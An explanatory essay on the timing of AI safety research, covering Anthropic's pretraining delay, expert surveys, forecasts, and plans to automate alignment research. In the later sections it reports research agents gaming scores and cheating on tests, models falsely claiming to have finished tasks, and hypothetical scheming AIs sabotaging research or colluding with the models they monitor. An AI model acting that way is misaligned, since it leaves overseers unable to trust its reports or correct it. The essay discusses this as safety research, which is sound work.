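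On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. No particular incident had prompted the decision, and smaller-scale research would go on as usual. Anthropic had also stopped general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It had met its goal for testing some of those filters less than two months earlier.

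In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave a median estimate that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days, or 8 to 12 hours for each week of delay. The postponement is shorter than the delay because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime and other companies have not stopped.

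The delay adds very little time before dangerous AI arrives. It may still be useful if Anthropic spends the six weeks on protections that it would otherwise have added to the next model too late or not at all. Amodei's delay is more limited than the full pause in Gan's model, and its value depends on how much of its effort Anthropic actually redirects.

Amodei also announced an experiment that more directly addresses the problem of learning from a system in time. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable, so safety researchers can examine the model before it helps build its successor. Højmark and colleagues published their study of o3 about fifteen months after OpenAI released the model.

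## Expert surveys and forecasts

People who work on AI safety have an interest in believing that their work is timely. Most other AI researchers do not, and they know current techniques at least as well, though they may prefer to think that their own field is harmless. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed them in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and asked something close to whether safety research should wait.

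### An important problem for another day

The question concerns an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook. He argues that an AI pursues the goal people give it, which may leave out something they value. A capable enough AI will also try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help with its task. Russell compares the result to the story of King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." Respondents read a summary of the argument and said how important the problem is, how valuable it is to work on it "today, compared to other problems in AI", and how hard it is.

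*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of people who had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. About a fifth of those invited took part, 352 people in all. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports the answers of 738 people from a new group drawn from the same conferences. Each person received only some of the survey's questions.

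| Question | Answer | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | Not a real problem | 11% | 4% |
| | Not an important problem | 19% | 14% |
| | Moderately important | 31% | 24% |
| | Very important | 34% | 37% |
| | Among the most important in the field | 5% | 21% |
| Value of working on it today | Much less than other problems | 22% | 10% |
| | Less | 41% | 30% |
| | The same | 28% | 33% |
| | More | 7% | 19% |
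| | Much more | 1.4% | 8% |
| Difficulty | Much easier than other problems | 7% | 5% |
| | Easier | 19% | 9% |
| | The same | 42% | 29% |
| | Harder | 23% | 31% |
| | Much harder | 10% | 26% |

In 2016, 70 per cent of respondents thought the problem at least moderately important, but only 36 per cent thought that working on it was at least as valuable as working on other problems. That share had risen to 60 per cent by 2022. Although 58 per cent of respondents in 2022 called the problem very important or among the most important, only 27 per cent thought present work on it was more valuable than work on other problems.

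The 2023 survey was much larger, with 2,778 researchers from six conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, journal version October 2025) reports that 54 per cent called the problem very important or among the most important, and 57 per cent thought it harder or much harder than other problems. Again, respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today.

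Many researchers must therefore have thought the problem very important but not thought it deserved extra work now. If the same people answered both questions, at least 31 per cent held this combination of views in each survey, 2016 and 2022. Support for working on the problem now rose a lot between the surveys, but the problem's perceived importance rose by about as much.

### Whether these answers favour waiting

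Scott Alexander, who disclosed a personal tie to the survey's lead author, discussed the 2016 results on his blog, Slate Star Codex. On his charitable reading, researchers found it plausible that AI could have badly chosen goals but saw little point in working on the problem yet. He also suggested a less charitable reading, that they behave like people who agree that the poor need money more than they themselves need luxuries but buy the luxuries anyway.

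The low ratings have other possible explanations unrelated to timing. The question compares this problem with "other problems in AI", and a researcher may think several of those are very important too. She may also think the problem is so hard that work on it would achieve little, whether in 2022 or in 2040. A third of respondents in 2016 and 57 per cent in 2022 rated it harder than other problems, so this doubt could explain many of the low ratings.

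Changes over time help somewhat in choosing between these explanations. Between 2016 and 2022, support for present work rose along with the share of respondents who saw the problem as hard, which suggests that difficulty wasn't the main deterrent. Distance in time doesn't explain the answers very well either, since their general pattern stayed the same between 2022 and 2023 even though the date by which respondents gave even odds of AI outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier. However, these comparisons are between different groups of people, and nobody has published data on whether those who expect AI later are also the ones who would delay the work.

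If Ord's argument is right, support should have risen between 2016 and 2022, because by 2022 researchers had seen large language models and knew more about what they might have to make safe. But a general growth in concern would produce the same rise. To distinguish these explanations, surveyors would have to ask each respondent how much a year of research on the problem would achieve now and how much in ten years.

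Another result makes it less likely that researchers generally prefer to wait. The share who said society should prioritise AI safety research "more" or "much more" was 49 per cent in 2016, 69 per cent in 2022 and 70 per cent in 2023. The definition covered work on making AI easier to interpret, long-term existential risks, mathematical proofs about AI systems, and policy. Researchers may want more of this work now but want to leave Russell's problem for later, which would be consistent with thinking that waiting helps some projects more than others.

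Respondents also held some beliefs that favour waiting. In all three surveys, the median respondent gave only a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of first outperforming them at every task. If they are right, researchers will probably have years to study very capable systems before far more capable ones arrive.

Respondents were less sure how much people would learn in the time available. In 2023, 61 per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. The median respondent gave roughly even odds that in 2043 at least some leading systems could be trusted to explain their actions accurately. Although the two questions differ in more than the date, the answers suggest that respondents expected progress over those fifteen years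 but were unsure it would be enough.

### How much weight the answers can bear

Small changes in wording greatly changed the answers in these surveys. In 2023, respondents who were asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people gave even odds by 2047. Others, asked the same thing about every occupation, gave even odds by 2116. Among those asked about tasks, people who named a year for a given probability reached even odds in 17 years, while people who named a probability for a given year reached them in 34. Given these effects, some respondents may not have read the word "today" in the question about Russell's problem as asking about timing.

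The respondents' forecasts have also been wrong in both directions, some too early and others too late. In 2016 they expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee within about six years, and in 2023 they still placed it in the future. They were far too cautious about mathematics. In the 2023 survey, they expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem without human help (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, preprint). In May 2026, according to The Decoder, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946.

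Only 7.6 per cent of respondents in 2023 said they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI. Fifty-five per cent attributed concern about future AI risks almost entirely or to a large extent to misunderstandings of AI research. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), 74 respondents described the main misunderstandings. The most common complaint, from 13 of them, was that people underestimate how far away AGI is at the current rate of progress.

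### Surveys that asked something else

In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), sociologists at University College London object to the way AI Impacts frames its questions. They argue that asking researchers for the probability of catastrophe treats them as if they had privileged access to the future, and hides the variety of their opinions. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. In the summer of 2024, the sociologists asked 4,260 researchers a more open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

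Respondents named malicious use most often (11 per cent), followed by misuse (10 per cent) and misinformation (9 per cent). About 3 per cent named existential risk and another 4 per cent alignment and control. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers and policymakers should work on harms that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones.

The two sets of results conflict less than this suggests. A researcher can give extinction a 5 per cent chance, as the median respondent did in 2023, and still worry most about misinformation. False information also came first when AI Impacts asked how much concern various dangers deserved. O'Donovan and colleagues did not ask when anyone should work on the risks they listed. Their advice resembles the argument that we should choose nearer risks because we are nearsighted, and it leaves open who should prepare for the distant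 ones, and when.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 experts on nine statements, none of which was about whether safety research should wait. Of these experts, 42 per cent agreed that AGI, which Field defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists, "is too far away to be worth worrying about". Yet 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 19 per cent must have agreed with both statements. They may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI, or they may not have noticed the tension.

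Another result from Field's survey is more relevant to the information advantage. Only 27 per cent agreed that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI. On a scale from 1 to 5, academics rated this statement 2.4 on average and safety researchers 3.6. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to lead to AGI. Waiting offers less to anyone who thinks the decisive technique is already in use, so safety researchers and academics could accept all of Ord's reasoning and still disagree about when to start.

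These polls predate the models of 2026, and Field's sample is small, with about ten safety researchers, most of them recruited through one fellowship. Field also found that 63 per cent of the experts had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the term for the tendency to seek resources and survival that Russell describes. Those who knew the term were less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak, at −0.23. The causation may also run the other way, since people worried about AI have a reason to read about it.

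### Three sceptics and a reply

Some prominent researchers have openly stated a view that the survey answers only suggest. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, said he didn't worry about AI turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. People had never set foot on the planet, so he could see no productive way to work on the problem.

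Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a more technical objection in May 2024. He wrote on social media that people would need "the beginning of a hint of a design" for a system smarter than a house cat before they could urgently work out how to control AI much smarter than humans. He compared the demand to asking engineers in 1925 to make transatlantic jets safe. The turbojet had not yet been invented, he argued, and jets later became safe through decades of careful engineering, without any special recipe.

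Robin Hanson expects people to learn about control problems mostly while building and using concrete systems, except in a sudden takeoff. He sees no reason why AI should differ from other technologies in this respect.

Each of these positions depends on a different fact about AI. Ng's comparison fails if AGI is close, whatever its design. Someone who thinks today's language models will lead to AGI can reject LeCun's comparison, however far off AGI is, because on that view the design can already be studied. Hanson's position assumes that failures will be small and frequent enough to learn from. LeCun's comparison with aircraft is weak because it relies on the same assumption. Engineers learned a great deal from crashes because a crash killed the people on board but left others alive to improve the next aeroplane.

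Russell answered Ng's comparison with Mars in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He argued that the right time to start work on a danger depends on both when it will arrive and how long the solution will take. If astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. He also thought a better Mars comparison would be a plan to move humanity there without considering what people would breathe, because companies are already spending heavily to create very capable AI.

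The asteroid analogy answers Ng's objection well but LeCun's poorly. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and know roughly what it consists of, so the people preparing for it can foresee the problem in detail. The settlers' need for air is a closer analogy to AI. Planners can be sure of that need before anyone has designed a spacecraft, although they can't fit the oxygen tanks until they know the size of the cabin. Similarly, the descriptions of problems in early AI safety research have lasted better than its methods.

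Russell's rule also affects how to read the survey answers about difficulty. A hard problem usually takes longer to solve, so the 57 per cent who rated his problem harder than others had a reason to want work on it to start sooner. They would have a reason to leave it alone only if they thought it hopeless or expected better knowledge to make it much easier.

### Forecasts of different events

Forecasts made in 2026 differ by decades, partly because the forecasters are predicting different events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives new dates from specialists and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate prediction. The panel considered AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and assumed that this will happen at some point this century.

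Three researchers gave much earlier warnings in November. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, estimated the chance of "Minimal AGI", his term for AI that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, Paul Christiano talked about AI seizing control. In a debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave separate forecasts for full automation and for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI until it is better than any human expert.

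| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 (provisional) |
| Christiano | AI takeover | "High risk" within three years |
| Erdil | Intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Superforecasters on the institute's panel | AI better than top professionals at all mainly non-physical jobs | Median 2047 |
| Experts on the institute's panel | The same | Median 2050 |

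The forecasts differ partly because they are about different events. Legg's forecast of Minimal AGI in 2027 and the superforecasters' forecast of 2047 could both be right if it takes twenty years to get from typical human ability to the level of the best professionals in every office job. But definitions can't explain all of the difference. Full automation is at least as demanding as outperforming professionals at non-physical work, yet Erdil's median for it is seven to ten years earlier than the panel's. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, close to Erdil's date.

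The events also affect the case for waiting differently. Safety research has to be finished before a takeover to help prevent it. If Christiano is right, a team that began a three-year project in December 2026 would finish just as his period of high risk ended, and a team that waited a year would spend the whole period unprepared. He put no number on the risk, so nobody can calculate how much more productive later work would have to be to make up for the delay.

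Minimal AGI may be the first system from which researchers can learn what they have been waiting to learn, so it is not necessarily a deadline. In that case, an early date for it would shorten the wait. Legg's 65 per cent estimate does not cover how long people would then have before a dangerous system arrived.

Erdil's forecast of an intelligence explosion is easier to use as a deadline, because the event would leave little time for research afterwards. If only productivity and the deadline matter, a team that delays its work until the start of 2029 has about an 80 per cent chance of still being in time, so waiting is worthwhile if it makes the work more than 25 per cent more productive. If the superforecasters' event is the deadline instead, work delayed until 2047 has an even chance of coming too late, and would have to be more than twice as productive to justify the delay. These calculations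 leave out the time the project itself takes, so they make waiting look better than it is.

Anyone who plans to start a fixed number of years before AI arrives also has to deal with changing forecasts. In 2022, a researcher who trusted the AI Impacts survey and wanted twenty years of preparation would have planned to begin in 2040. Fourteen months later, the same survey's new results would have moved her start date to 2027.

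## Leaving safety research to AI systems

The case for waiting is strongest if the later researchers are AI systems. People who start a project in 2030 will know more than people who start it today, but they will work at about the same speed and cost about as much. AI agents, models that plan and carry out long tasks by themselves, could be faster and cheaper as well as better informed. Anthropic argues that automating alignment research becomes more important as AI begins to build its own successors, because safety research has to keep pace with it.

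Cheap labour is a separate gain from the information advantage. In the experiments in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an AI agent cost about 4 dollars an hour to run, and the human researchers cost 150. At those prices a funder can buy about 37 hours of an agent's time for one hour of a person's, even if nobody learns anything new about the technique.

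Cheap AI labour can even make it less valuable to know which techniques will be used. By Christiano's limit, knowing which of four equally likely architectures will win brings at most a fourfold gain. If an agent achieved as much in an hour as a person, a team of agents could prepare for all four for about a ninth of what it would cost people to prepare for one.

### The wait calculation

Around the start of 2025, the AI safety researcher Daniel Paleka applied an idea from space travel to his own work. A probe sent to Alpha Centauri in 2025 would probably arrive after one sent in 2040, because propulsion will improve. Similarly, a training run of several years that began in 2022 would not have produced a better language model than a much shorter run that began in 2024.

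Paleka thought that AI was also making research code faster to write. AI agents could already do programming tasks that took machine-learning researchers up to two hours, although models were improving more slowly at coming up with ideas. He suggested assuming that the coding time for a project halves every year, so a year of engineering becomes six months if the project starts a year later and three months if it starts two years later. He also suggested that before starting anything large, researchers write down why they need to do it this year rather than in two years, when it would take a quarter of the engineering time. The rule rests almost entirely on coding getting faster, and doesn't depend on when AGI arrives or on anyone learning more about the systems that matter.

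The halving was only a working assumption. If it was right, coding time should have fallen by more than half by the spring of 2026, but the estimates from METR and from Anthropic's staff differ too much to show whether it did.

The comparison with a space probe is also flawed because a probe keeps the same engine for the whole journey, whereas researchers can change tools partway through a project. Suppose a project needs three years of coding with today's tools, and coding speed doubles steadily every year. A team that starts now and adopts new tools as they appear will finish in about 19 and a half months. A team that waits a year will finish after about 24 months, having worked for only 12 of them. Waiting saves about seven months of labour but delays the result by about five. The delay is worthwhile if the team has something else useful to do in the meantime, but not if somebody needs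 the result soon.

Paleka tested his rule on the five papers he worked on in 2024 and judged that three had come at the right time. One showed how to steal part of a commercial language model, and researchers should normally publish security flaws as soon as they can. Another set out open problems in making language models safe, which gave other researchers a reference to work from. The third found that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses a request, and other groups soon built on the result.

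Paleka thought the other two papers were premature. One reported on a competition in which teams attacked and defended language models. Those models were already outdated, and he expected the same study to be cheaper and more relevant in 2026. The other tested whether AI forecasters contradict themselves. Few AI forecasters were good enough yet for the test to be of much use, and he had put a lot of engineering into a 56-page paper when a quick 15-page one might have been enough. He concluded that half the papers were mistimed, although he described only two of the five that way.

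Of the two premature papers, the competition paper lost value mainly because the models changed, which is an example of the information advantage, and the forecasting paper mainly because the same engineering would soon take much less effort. Paleka was judging his own work from memory, and he did not account for whether someone else would have done it anyway. For example, another group independently published much of the model-stealing result a week later.

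Paleka would not delay research on security flaws, research that other people need before they can continue, or projects that teach skills with lasting value. He would also go ahead with studies of current systems that could influence a live policy debate, and with demonstrations meant to draw others into a new area. These last two depend on ideas spreading from person to person, which takes time however easy coding becomes. He thought that on short timelines they made sense only for researchers with enough standing, or a good enough plan, to reach the right people quickly.

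### What AI agents have achieved

Agents have done best on problems where a computer can score the answer. In the weak-to-strong experiment by Wen and colleagues, nine agents worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and did far better than the two human researchers. The work cost about $18,000 in total.

The agents also found ways to raise their score without solving the problem, and Wen and colleagues had predicted none of them. The agents reran the same method with different random starting points and kept the highest-scoring result. They worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. When the task was to judge computer programs with the help of a weaker model, they ran the programs instead. Limiting submissions helped only if the limit was extremely strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

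Chen and colleagues gave agents a task closer to a company's everyday safety work. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, retrained small models to reduce one of ten known faults, such as flattery, deception or obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault for up to two days. Each fault had three to five tests. On each test, the researchers measured the share of the gap between the old score and a perfect score that a method closed, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 80 per cent of the gap on two tests and none on a third has an ordinary average of 53 per cent but a geometric mean of zero, so agents gained nothing by neglecting a test.

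The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a further test that the agents never saw. Twenty-eight safety researchers also spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and because the best of about 150 scored attempts will score highly partly by luck. Agents that began from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

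In an early trial of using one AI to align a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the unfinished Opus scored 65 per cent on an audit of its behaviour. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. But the audit covered only the ten faults that Sonnet was trying to fix, and nobody checked whether the improvement would last through a long period of reinforcement learning on other tasks. Across the main experiments, a monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

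Agents have done much worse when they had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave an agent six days and $3,000 worth of model use to answer each one. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original papers' authors reviewed the agents' papers as if for a conference and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

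The agents began with ideas much like the authors' own, then tested them on small or artificial datasets and reported the weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, they added caveats instead of changing the research, and both finished with more than half of the money unspent. A run with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced nearly all of these failures. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. However, *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) also finds that people still play a pivotal part in generating ideas. It adds that current research agents are not good enough at finding reward hacks, a serious weakness in a safety researcher.

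Experience inside the AI companies is also mixed. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, 2026). By late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

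The figure of 88 per cent is a share of code changes, not of hours worked, and a person may steer a change with a single sentence. The hours matter more because if people still have to do a fifth of the work, a project can go at most five times as fast, however quickly agents do the rest. In the experiments by Wen and by Chen, people had done their share of the work beforehand by choosing the problem and building the tests.

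### Which research speeds up first

AI labour will also be available for capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful. In 2026 Wehner, an AI safety researcher, tried to forecast whether capabilities or alignment research would speed up tenfold first. If AI speeds up capabilities research tenfold in 2030 but alignment research only in 2032, one year could bring as much AI progress as the decade from 2015 to 2025, while anyone who had left safety work to AI would still be waiting. If alignment research speeds up first, researchers might solve the main safety problems before anyone urgently needs the solutions.

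Wehner scored five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research from 1 to 10 on seven factors. A higher score means AI can speed up the work more easily. The table gives the average for each group.

| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, quick feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.43 | 7.50 |
| Held back by labour more than by computing power | 2.5 | 8.07 | 4.45 |
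| Engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 4.94 | 7.09 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.52 | 5.57 |
| Companies' incentive to automate it | 0.5 | 3.95 | 9.13 |
| Low risk of sabotage by AI | 0.4 | 1.20 | 8.60 |
| Data to train on | 0.2 | 3.25 | 6.80 |
| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

Wehner concluded that most capabilities research will speed up tenfold before safety research does. Agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, scored highest, at 7.35, and alignment theory scored lowest, at 4.04. The search for better pretraining algorithms was the exception among the capabilities areas. It scored 5.37, lower than three of the safety areas, because its experiments need so much computing power.

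The scores are less precise than their decimals suggest. Wehner spent about a week on the forecast, combined personal ratings with those of three AI models, and warned that the result is sensitive to the weights. A big enough advance in AI might also speed up every area at nearly the same time. Still, feedback accounts for almost all of the gap in scores between safety and capabilities research. If safety research had equally good feedback, its average would rise from 5.21 to 6.39. The experiments support this, since agents made progress within hours on faults that already had good tests.

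### Research that is hard to check

Some safety research will probably never have good feedback. In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained why by sorting research according to how people evaluate it. They judge some work by whether a number goes up or down, such as how often a model cheats. Ordinary experimental science rarely has a single number, but it produces predictions that people can test, and scientists have usually come to agree about the results. People can evaluate conceptual research, such as philosophy or speculation about the far future, only by thinking and arguing about it, and they often disagree indefinitely.

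On this account, much alignment research is ordinary science, but some is conceptual. Researchers have to imagine dangers nobody has seen, criticise methods nobody can test yet, and judge whether a large and varied set of evidence shows that a system is safe. It helps to know that a human colleague is honestly trying to get the right answer. This is harder to know about an AI, so researchers have to rely more on checking the work itself.

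Carlsmith still thinks people should try very hard to automate alignment research, aiming for an AI that safely does it at least as well as the best human experts. Building such an AI should be no harder than building a safe superintelligence, and it could then do much of the remaining work quickly. He is cautiously optimistic that people can get that far mainly by experiment. The automated experimenters could then look for better ways to check conceptual work, for instance by testing whether people judge difficult arguments more accurately after hearing two AIs debate them.

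Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues are more worried about this stage in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). Under the plan they examine, each generation of AI helps estimate how likely the next is to be scheming, meaning secretly pursuing its own aim. They argue that the estimate could be convincing but disastrously wrong even if every AI involved is well-meaning. Because the agents learn from human approval, the mistakes left in their work will tend to be the ones people are worst at noticing.

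AI agents that do research are also likely to make the same mistakes as each other, because they share the same training and often the same underlying model. Suppose ten studies all suggest that a new system is safe, and each has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten rely on one assumption that the agents share, it could be as high as one in ten. A reviewer who reads the studies one by one might find nothing wrong with any of them.

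In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Physicists believed for decades that light travels through an ether, until experiments forced them to abandon the idea. But in AI safety, a company might release a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues point out that current models already misreport their work on hard tasks. Given impossible coding problems, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29 per cent of cases. People can still catch many of these errors fairly easily, but that may change as the tasks become harder to check.

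### AI researchers that cannot be trusted

A scheming AI would defeat the plan more directly. Carlsmith writes that it could sabotage the research or hold back its best work while appearing to try. Sabotage is harder to catch than carelessness because a saboteur chooses errors that a reviewer is likely to miss. A scheming AI could also behave well in the experiments people use to predict how it will act elsewhere. Running many copies of it would not help, and could do more damage than running one.

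Carlsmith sees three ways around the problem. The first AIs able to do the work may not scheme, perhaps because they have no long-term goals. Researchers may learn to detect scheming and train it away. Failing that, people could use work from AIs they don't trust, but only work they can check very thoroughly, and only until they learn how to rule out scheming. He says this last option should frighten people, and that if they need it, they should first look for another plan, such as slowing AI development.

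Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of 2025 were scheming. But somebody has to establish the same about the first AI systems that do safety research before relying on them, so the case for deferring research on detecting scheming is weak. He also worries that companies will put too little time, money and computing power into automated safety research. Even if it works, he thinks rushing through a great deal of it during a fast takeoff would be extremely dangerous.

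### What early work gives to later AI researchers

If AI does most of the research, work that people leave unfinished may still be useful. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) argues that later AI systems can use a half-developed theory to decide what to work on. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about which ideas are promising. On this view, agent foundations could be worth pursuing even if people would need decades to finish it, because they don't have to finish it themselves.

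Commenters raised several objections to the argument. One pointed out that somebody has to choose to spend AI labour on the theory, so it will probably make no progress unless the leaders of AI companies respect it. Another replied that outsiders can use nearly the best models too, and can give them a research problem without a company's permission. This access may not last, because companies could keep their strongest models for themselves, or use most of their computing power on their own research once AI is doing that research.

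Other readers doubted that the unfinished theory would be very useful. One guessed that short timelines make long-term research about ten times less useful, because it takes time away from work on present systems or policy. The same reader warned that giving the theory to AI systems could entrench bad ideas if the theory is misguided. This reader also suspected that theorists like the argument because it justifies what they already do. Another objected that the AI doing the research would be misaligned.

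One comment compared AI safety research with research on ageing. Even if AI eventually solves ageing, it will need records of how people change over many years, and nobody can produce those records quickly afterwards. The versions of o3 that OpenAI saved during training are similar, because even plentiful AI labour could not replace them later if OpenAI had not kept them.

Experiments on today's models may also stay useful for longer than Paleka's rule suggests. *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety* accepts most of the case for waiting but argues that future researchers might still use models about as capable as current ones. One of its two reasons is that people may be unable to show that much stronger models are not scheming, so they may need weaker models to monitor the stronger ones or to serve as a clean comparison in experiments.

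The second reason is computing power. Once AI does the research, experiments will use much more computing power than the AI researchers themselves, so researchers will have a strong incentive to shrink them. Suppose an experiment runs a large model a million times, and an AI researcher of the same size needs only 1,000 runs to plan it. If the AI researcher spends ten times as much effort on planning and finds an equally informative version on a model that needs a hundredth of the computing power, the total falls from the equivalent of 1,001,000 runs of the large model to 20,000. A smaller experiment is rarely quite as informative as the original. Still, methods and test environments that people develop on small models now could be useful for automated research later, provided that the results carry over to larger models. They may not, as Anthropic found when it tried and failed to use one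 of the agents' weak-to-strong methods on Claude Sonnet 4.

### What people have to prepare

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* that telling a future AI to "solve alignment" is a bad plan. The instruction is too vague, and people would have no reason to trust the AI and would struggle to recognise a good answer unless they had already thought hard about how to judge one. He wants researchers to prepare now, starting by automating procedures that people already understand, which requires less capable AI than automating the whole research process.

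One of his examples is a model that monitors other models for bad behaviour. Before a new model arrives, researchers can build tests for whether it would collude with the models it monitors, hides its abilities, or is badly misaligned. When it arrives, they run the tests and, if it passes, start using it immediately. They first need a way to measure whether the model recognises a test, because they can't rely on the other results without it.

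People also need to build the measures that agents will work towards. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations, and judging by Wehner's scores, better feedback would do more than anything else to help safety research keep up. The measures have to withstand agents that exploit every loophole, as the weak-to-strong agents did, and cover faults that nobody has a test for yet. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model on the history of earlier generations of AI to predict which new faults the next generation will have.

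Hobbhahn suggests that some researchers write detailed proposals for experiments instead of running them, so that AI agents can start on many at once. This suits research that divides easily into separate projects better than work in which each step depends on the last. Wehner adds that researchers should publish their notes and failed experiments so that AI systems could learn from them. He also suggests that companies could let safety teams use each new model for a month before anyone uses it to improve capabilities. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a shorter version of this.

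Hobbhahn expects AI systems as good as the best human researchers to make almost all of this preparation obsolete. He still wants it done, because it would let people use each model to make the next one safer without losing months at the start. Some of what they need will also take a long time even with plenty of AI labour. Improving the physical security of computing hardware or persuading a start-up's staff to handle powerful models with something closer to military discipline can take months or years.
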